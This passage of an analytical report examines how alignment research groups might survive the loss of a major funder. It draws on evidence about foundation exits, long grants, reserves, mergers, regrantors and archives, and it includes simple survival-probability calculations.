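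*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) estimated that MacArthur had given about $15 million a year, roughly a third of the $47 million a year that private philanthropy spent on nuclear issues. Some of its grantees had few other major funders. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reported in 2024 that, of the fields MacArthur was leaving, the nuclear field faced the most acute problems.

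The MacArthur Foundation gave ten of the field's main organizations $12.8 million in flexible funding as it left, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), which is based on interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. All ten tried to raise money elsewhere, and nearly half replaced at least some of MacArthur's money. Most still worried about whether they could carry on as before. A couple thought their organization or the field was in crisis, and a couple felt confident.

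The evaluation does not report how many grantees closed, and its last interviews took place within months of the program's end. Some grantees may still have been spending their final grants, so they could have closed later. A good follow-up would calculate how much of each organization's income came from MacArthur, for every organization it funded before 2021, and check whether the most dependent ones have closed more often since.

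Even that would not be a perfect experiment, because MacArthur tried to limit the damage. It spent roughly $30 million over three years as it withdrew, and *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, published by the foundation, describes its efforts to provide transitional funding and its talks with potential new donors. Longview Philanthropy also started a nuclear program and expected to give about $10 million a year, which would replace two-thirds of the lost money. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 may have made other donors more interested. So a low closure rate would not show that groups can survive a funder's sudden exit.

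A donor's exit can also drive people out of a field, which a count of closures doesn't measure. Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" as experts left the field. A few grantees later told the evaluators that women and people of color who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. An organization that stays open after losing its junior researchers may have nobody to take over when the senior ones retire.

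Toma also thought that some organizations should merge or close. She argued that a foundation can keep a grantee going for years as its only funder without giving it enough money to do its best work. If this is common, relying on one donor could keep closures rare while the donor stays, then lead to many at once when the donor leaves. A study that covered only the years before the donor left would make relying on one donor look safe.

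The same problem applies to alignment, where the main funder, Coefficient Giving, has been growing and has not left. Alignment also depends on Coefficient Giving much more than nuclear security depended on MacArthur. The other nuclear funders would have had to give about 1.5 times as much as they did to replace MacArthur's money. The other funders in Manifund's table would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did to replace Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants. On this year's expected figures, they would have to give 2.2 times as much.

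For alignment groups, the nuclear case is mildly reassuring about losing a funder that provides a third of a field's money and gives three years' notice. The cohort's eight nonprofits survived FTX's sudden collapse, which is also mildly reassuring, though Coefficient was still there to help. Neither these cases nor the research on types of income can show what would happen if Coefficient left.

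## What funders can do to keep research going

A funder who worries about a large donor leaving has to decide whether to try to keep certain organizations open or to keep people working on certain questions, such as how to tell when an AI model is deceiving someone. A grant that helps with one of these aims may do little for the other. MIRI survived by giving up the question it was studying, whereas after the Future of Humanity Institute closed, people kept working on several of the questions it had been the first to study.

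### Several groups or one

Suppose a group has a 10 percent chance of closing each year. Its chance of lasting five years is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If three independent groups work on the same question, the chance that all three close within five years is 0.41³, or 7 percent, which leaves a 93 percent chance that at least one is still open.

If there is also a 5 percent chance each year of a shock that closes all three groups at once, such as the loss of a shared funder, the chance of getting through five years without a shock is 0.95^5, or 77 percent. The chance that at least one group survives is then 0.77 × 0.93, or about 72 percent.

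| Who works on the question | Shared risk per year | Chance that someone still does after five years |
|---|---|---|
| One group | None | 59% |
| Three groups | None | 93% |
| Three groups | 5% | 72% |
| Four groups | 5% | 75% |
| Three groups | 2.5% | 82% |

With a shared risk of 5 percent, even a hundred groups couldn't raise the figure above 77 percent. Once three groups are working on a question, a funder would do better to halve the groups' shared risk than to fund a fourth group.

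The example assumes that closure rates stay constant, no group changes its subject and nobody starts a new group. It also counts the research as continuing even if only the weakest of the three groups survives. The shared shock is added to each group's 10 percent risk. If it were part of that 10 percent, the chance that the research continues would be 76 percent rather than 72.

Three groups also cost three times as much as one. A funder could split one group's budget three ways, but the smaller groups would probably close more often. Even if each had a 20 percent chance of closing each year, the chance that at least one would last five years would be 70 percent, compared with 59 percent for the single group. But a group of one or two researchers may get much less than a third as much done as a group of five.

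### Longer grants

Multi-year unrestricted grants let a group spend the money on whatever it needs, start a three-year project, and write fewer applications. They also give a funder fewer chances to drop a group by mistake. Suppose each renewal has a 10 percent chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the research. A group with a five-year grant needs no renewals in that time, while a group on one-year grants needs four and has a 66 percent chance of getting them all.

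The Ford Foundation tested this approach through BUILD, a program that began in 2016 and offered five years of flexible funding and help with areas such as governance and financial management. *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 110 of the program's 289 grantees. In 2024, 85 percent said they were more financially resilient than before the program, and 83 percent said it had contributed to their impact to a large extent.

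These findings are grantees' opinions, not survival data. Ford commissioned the evaluation, there was no control group, and many grantees still hoped for more money from Ford. Only five respondents knew they would get no more, so the survey shows very little about what happens when a long grant ends. The share who said their growth would not be sustainable after the grant rose from 16 percent in 2021 to 30 percent in 2024.

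The philanthropist MacKenzie Scott has given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organizations, with no restrictions on how or when they spend it. Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues (2025) surveyed 813 recipients for *Breaking the Mold*, the Center for Effective Philanthropy's final study of these gifts. Nearly 90 percent said the gift had moderately or significantly strengthened their long-term finances, and fewer than 10 percent expected a lot of difficulty covering the costs of what the gift had funded. Tax filings showed that, two years after the gift, the median recipient's reserves covered twice as many months of spending as those of comparable nonprofits.

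*How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?* (Walsh, 2025) had less encouraging results. It compared how finances changed at 567 of Scott's recipients and at four similar nonprofits for each. Within two years, recipients had raised their spending by a total of 106 percent of the average gift, but their reserves had not clearly grown relative to their spending.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Walsh found that recipients attracted extra donations and government grants worth 64 percent of the average gift, so they could spend more than the gift and still have money left. But their budgets were also larger, so each dollar saved covered less time. Walsh's estimate for reserves is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase.

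Walsh calculates that if donations and spending stayed at their new levels, recipients would use up the gift in about five years and then have to cut back. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues surveyed recipients one to four years after the gift, which may be too early to see any trouble. Neither study shows whether large gifts prevent closures or only delay them. This may become harder to find out, because most of Scott's 2025 gifts went to earlier recipients (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2026).

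Scott also looked for stable finances and a track record of several years, and the median recipient in the survey had 50 staff, so the five researchers would probably not have qualified. Walsh's finding about pay may still apply to them. Pay rose by 9 percent for the highest-paid employee, 13.6 percent for the next four and 5.8 percent for other staff. Walsh suggests that some of the executives' increase may have been a misuse of the money, but did not test whether higher pay helped nonprofits keep people. An alignment group that competes with AI companies for researchers might have no better use for a windfall than raising pay.

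A funder's commitment to long grants can also change. Devex's *The Ford Foundation's BUILD initiative is over, but its influence isn't* reports that Ford ended BUILD partly to give its incoming president a clean slate, although more than 80 percent of Ford's grants are now flexible and multiyear.

### Reserves and endowments

A reserve gives a group time to find another funder. Suppose the five researchers lose their grant and have a 10 percent chance each month of securing a new one. Six months of savings would give them a 47 percent chance of finding one before the money runs out, and a year of savings would raise that to 72 percent. For a group with an annual budget of $1 million, six months of savings is $500,000, which a funder could provide by adding 10 percent to each annual payment for five years.

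Dwyer-Voss and colleagues could check the reserves of only the 22 BUILD grantees with usable financial statements. Their reserves covered a median of 10.4 months of spending, but the median increase during the program was just 0.9 months. Grantees with usable statements may also have been better run than the rest.

Some survival data on reserves exists, but it doesn't strongly support them. *The Survival of Nonprofits in the United States* (Henson, 2014) used tax records from 1998 to 2003 on 110,758 nonprofits, 1,857 of which failed. Assets and the return on them had the greatest effect on how long a nonprofit survived. Measures of liquidity and months of spending held in reserve had no clear effect.

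Most of those nonprofits probably had some income every year, whereas the five researchers' income could stop completely on a known date. Reserves should therefore matter more to the researchers, although this is inferred from how grants work and is not a research finding. Saving can also put donors off. *Do operating reserves stabilize spending by nonprofit organizations?* notes that people take a negative view of charities that seem to hoard money.

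An endowment is a much larger fund that a group invests so that the returns can cover its expenses. The five researchers would need a $20 million endowment to cover their budget by spending 5 percent of it each year. The same money could pay for four such groups for five years. Endowments make most sense for work that future funders might not want to support, such as criticism of the companies their wealth came from.

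Relying on investment income has its own risks. NC State University's *Key Trait Links Nonprofits That Bounce Back More Slowly From Economic Downturns* reports that nonprofits that do so are often less resilient in a downturn, and Lu and colleagues found that these nonprofits closed more often. An endowment also lets a group continue for decades without persuading anyone that its research is useful.

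### Telling groups where they stand

In 2024, 38 percent of BUILD grantees said that uncertainty about future funding had disrupted their planning, up from 25 percent in 2021. Ford's staff aimed to discuss next steps with grantees at least a year before each grant ended. But in early 2024, 56 percent of the grantees who had started in 2019 still didn't know what would happen after their grants ended that year. These figures also come from surveys, but grantees had reasons to flatter Ford, so their complaints are probably more informative than their praise.

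The former president of ROC United, a restaurant workers' organization, said that BUILD provided about 20 percent of its budget, and that by the time the group learned whether the money would continue, it was too late to plan its hiring. Fern, an environmental group that got 10 to 15 percent of its budget from BUILD, knew early that the funding would end and found this helpful.

A funder that wants to stop can pay for this time with an exit grant, as MacArthur did when it left nuclear security. The five researchers' funder would spend $1 million on a final year of work it no longer believes in. Some of the researchers might also leave as soon as they heard. That would hurt the group, but if they joined another group working on deception, the research might continue with little loss.

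Funders can also help, at less expense, by setting deadlines for their decisions. If the Long-Term Future Fund had promised AI Safety Support an answer by a certain date, the group could have started looking for money elsewhere months earlier. Giving a reason for a rejection also helps, because it keeps other donors from mistaking a funder's shortage of money for doubts about the group. With the applicant's permission, a funder could publish whether it had run out of money, considered the work outside its scope or found the proposal unconvincing. However, applicants with unconvincing proposals would probably refuse permission, and donors would soon treat a missing reason as a bad sign.

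Evidence on whether deadlines and reasons prevent closures is hard to find. The closest is *How do Foundations Help Charities (Beyond Giving them Money)? (2026)*, a study of applicants to a $100 million funding competition. The foundation behind the competition offered some unsuccessful applicants publicity, introductions and advice. This help substantially improved the smaller charities' later fundraising and generated more than $40 million in all. The study measured income rather than survival, but it suggests that funders can do a lot to help groups they turn down.

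### Sharing an organization

Small groups can save time by working inside a larger charity, called a fiscal sponsor, which typically handles payroll, accounts and legal paperwork. This should help most with the problems of being new. Stopping is also easier, because there is no separate charity to dissolve.

A fiscally sponsored project gives up control to its sponsor. Nonprofit Brief's *Who Owns the Money in a Fiscally Sponsored Project?* (2026) explains that under the most comprehensive arrangement, the project has no legal existence of its own and the sponsor owns all the money it raises. In most such arrangements, the sponsor also owns the project's other assets while the relationship lasts. The five researchers should find out before they sign whether they could leave with their code and their remaining grant. The Future of Humanity Institute had willing donors but could not use their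 money without its host's permission.

Sharing a sponsor also carries a risk. If all three groups in the earlier example had the same sponsor and it went bankrupt, they could all close at once. Groups that share an accountant or an office but keep separate legal entities avoid most of this risk, although they save less time.

Funders can also support mergers. The Metropolitan Chicago Nonprofit Merger Research Project studied 25 mergers from 2004 to 2014. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Nonprofit Mergers That Work* reports that in 88 percent of cases, both organizations said they were better off. This isn't a success rate for mergers in general, because it comes from interviews with people who had helped carry out the mergers, and the researchers chose cases to show different types.

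The wave of nonprofit mergers that many people expected after the 2008 recession never came. Kellogg School of Management (2016) gives some reasons from the same project: mergers take time and money, good partners are hard to find, and the new organization has to combine two boards, staffs and cultures. Funders can at least help with the cost. Donors paid for 44 percent of the Chicago mergers, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2016).

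Merging also makes a line of research depend on one organization. If three independent groups each have a 10 percent chance of closing each year, there is a 93 percent chance that at least one will still be open after five years. A single merged group would need a closure rate of about 1.4 percent a year to match that. A merger is easier to justify if the groups are each too small to do good work, or if some of them would soon have closed anyway.

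### More people who can say yes

A large donor can give part of its budget to regrantors, who choose grantees on their own judgment. One grantmaker's mistake is then less likely to close a good group. If five regrantors each have a 50 percent chance of rejecting a good proposal, and they decide independently, the chance that all five reject it is about 3 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to bad proposals. If five regrantors each independently have a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one will approve it is 41 percent. Regrantors are therefore better suited to funding research that might be useless than work that might do damage, unless they tell each other about serious concerns.

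Small regrantors can also move quickly. Longview ran a pooled fund that took in $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, about $690 each, and said it could act on urgent opportunities within days. The total would pay the five researchers for a year and a half. Money from thousands of people also depends much less on any one fortune than money that a large donor gives to several regrantors. Having several regrantors can protect groups from a bad decision, but if all their money comes from one donor, groups are still exposed to a crash in that donor's fortune.

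### Keeping the work and the people

Funders can also prepare for closures. A group could deposit its code, data and notes on failed experiments in a public archive every year, while the people who understand them are still there. If each of the five researchers spent two weeks a year on this, that would be about 4 percent of their time. The study of disk drive patents suggests that written knowledge mostly survives a closure, so writing more down should help.

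Some work needs a new owner, because archiving it leaves no one to answer questions or fix bugs. In *Mission Critical* (2026), Fruchterman describes how the nonprofit Tech Matters found new homes for its programs when its federal funding disappeared. An alignment group could do the same with a set of tests for deception that other researchers use. Some of its material, such as methods for making a model behave deceptively, may be too dangerous to publish and would have to go to a trusted group instead.

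Portable support pays a researcher rather than an organization. If each of the five researchers had a fellowship they could take elsewhere, they could continue their work after the group closed. Coefficient Giving funds fellowships and career changes, though someone entering the field has different needs from someone whose group has just closed.

Fellowships would also make it easier to leave a group that is still open. That is good if the group is weak, but it could break up a strong team after one disagreement. A funder could avoid this by promising to give each researcher six months of pay only if the group closes. For five researchers earning, say, $150,000 a year, that would cost $375,000.

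### Where the three views conflict

The three views of why alignment groups close, or don't, lead to different priorities.

| What a funder can offer | What it mainly protects | Best evidence | View that favors it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long unrestricted grants | Organization | Grantee surveys and tax data on spending | Youth and small size |
| Reserves | Organization | Survival data, with no clear effect | Few donors |
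| Endowments | Organization | Financial data from downturns | Few donors |
| Notice and exit grants | Both | Grantee surveys | All three |
| Deadlines and reasons | Both | Indirect, from later fundraising | Few donors |
| Fiscal sponsorship | Organization | Mostly argument | Youth and small size |
| Mergers | Research | Interviews with merged organizations | Too few closures |
| Independent regrantors | Both | Mostly argument | Few donors |
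| Archives | Research | Patent citations and single cases | Too few closures |
| Portable support | Research | Mostly argument | Too few closures |

People disagree most about long grants. These grants protect slow research from impatient funders, but they also keep weak groups open, which is why Savoie and others who want more closures prefer to pay in stages. Suppose a foundation promises ten groups $1 million a year for five years and decides after two years that four of them are weak. It will spend another $12 million on those four. If it had kept the right to stop with a year's notice, it would spend $4 million and have $8 million for other groups.

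The savings are worth having only if the foundation is right about the four. It therefore seems sensible to give longer guarantees where early results reveal little, as in theoretical work, and a year's notice elsewhere. This would favor theorists who can make their work sound profound, so the foundation would still need expert reviewers.

Reserves cause a milder version of the same problem. Six months of savings gives a good group time to find another funder, but it also lets a group that several funders have rejected for good reasons put off closing. That delay lasts at most six months, whereas an endowment could support such a group indefinitely.

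### How many years matter

Funders also disagree about how long the research needs to last. Some people think the most important decisions for AI safety will come within a few years. The former employee who wrote about the Center for AI Policy's closure complained that many funders seem to act as if transformative AI were still decades away. If the most important decisions will come soon, funders have less to gain from making groups durable and more to lose from deciding slowly.

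| Years that matter | Group lasts that long at 10% a year | Group lasts that long at 5% a year | Time lost to a six-month wait for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 25% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 10% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 5% |

Halving the closure rate raises a group's chance of lasting two years by 9 percentage points, and its chance of lasting ten years by 25 points. Endowments look especially bad if only the next two years matter, because a group that spends 5 percent of its endowment a year will have used only about a tenth of it by then, and the rest will be spent too late to help.

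But forecasts of AI progress can be wrong. In 2025 the founder of a new AI safety group predicted that AI could take over most of the field's engineering and research within six months. In late 2026 Coefficient was still short of people for the projects it wanted to fund, so the prediction was probably too early. A foundation that had spent everything because of that prediction would have had nothing left for later years.

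The Future of Humanity Institute is an example of what research can produce when funders wait longer for results. Its best-known book on AI came out nine years after it opened, and a funder who wanted results in two years would have stopped long before then. But people remember this institute because it succeeded, and many others may have produced very little with nine years of funding.

A funder who is unsure whether the important period will be two years or ten would do better to decide quickly, give two-year grants that are easy to renew, and save some money for later. A compromise, such as a five-year plan, may suit neither forecast. Archives are useful in both cases, because they cost little now and somebody may need the work at short notice.

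### What alignment funders have done

Coefficient Giving, the largest alignment funder, mostly chose speed and growth in 2025 and 2026. It says it has changed how it works to act "at the speed the situation demands". In August 2026 it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025. It is also supporting grantees that want to become more ambitious. BUILD's grantees had trouble sustaining growth after their grants ended, so Coefficient's grantees should probably ask now what will happen when their own grants end.

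Large, established groups have received grants of two or three years, but smaller ones may get shorter grants. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which had a January 2026 deadline, described typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The call covered technical governance and policy rather than alignment research in general, and it offered general support for organizations. A group on two-year grants would need two renewals to cover five years.

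Funders have also put more effort into starting new groups. Coefficient's founder search, Project Tailwind, is meant to encourage ambitious new initiatives. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises a fellowship with Coefficient's technical grantmakers, lists founding new organizations as a possible project for fellows. Catalyze Impact ran a pilot incubation program in London in the winter of 2024–25 with eleven young organizations. Most of those that named a figure wanted between $50,000 and $700,000 to get started. Not all eleven are alignment groups, since some work on areas such as hardware security or whistleblower protection.

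New groups make it more likely that research on a question will continue after any one organization closes, as long as some of them work on the same question. They will also lead to more closures. If 20 new groups each get a substantial grant and then close at the best-guess rate of 6 percent a year, about five will have closed after five years. Since a funder can't know in advance which ones will close, it could pay for archives and agree on a notice period in each group's first grant.

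Progress on diversifying funding is harder to judge. Berger wrote that in 2025 Coefficient more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures. Longview also more than doubled its giving that year, according to Manifund. Both changes make the field less dependent on Good Ventures, though not necessarily less dependent on a few advisers.
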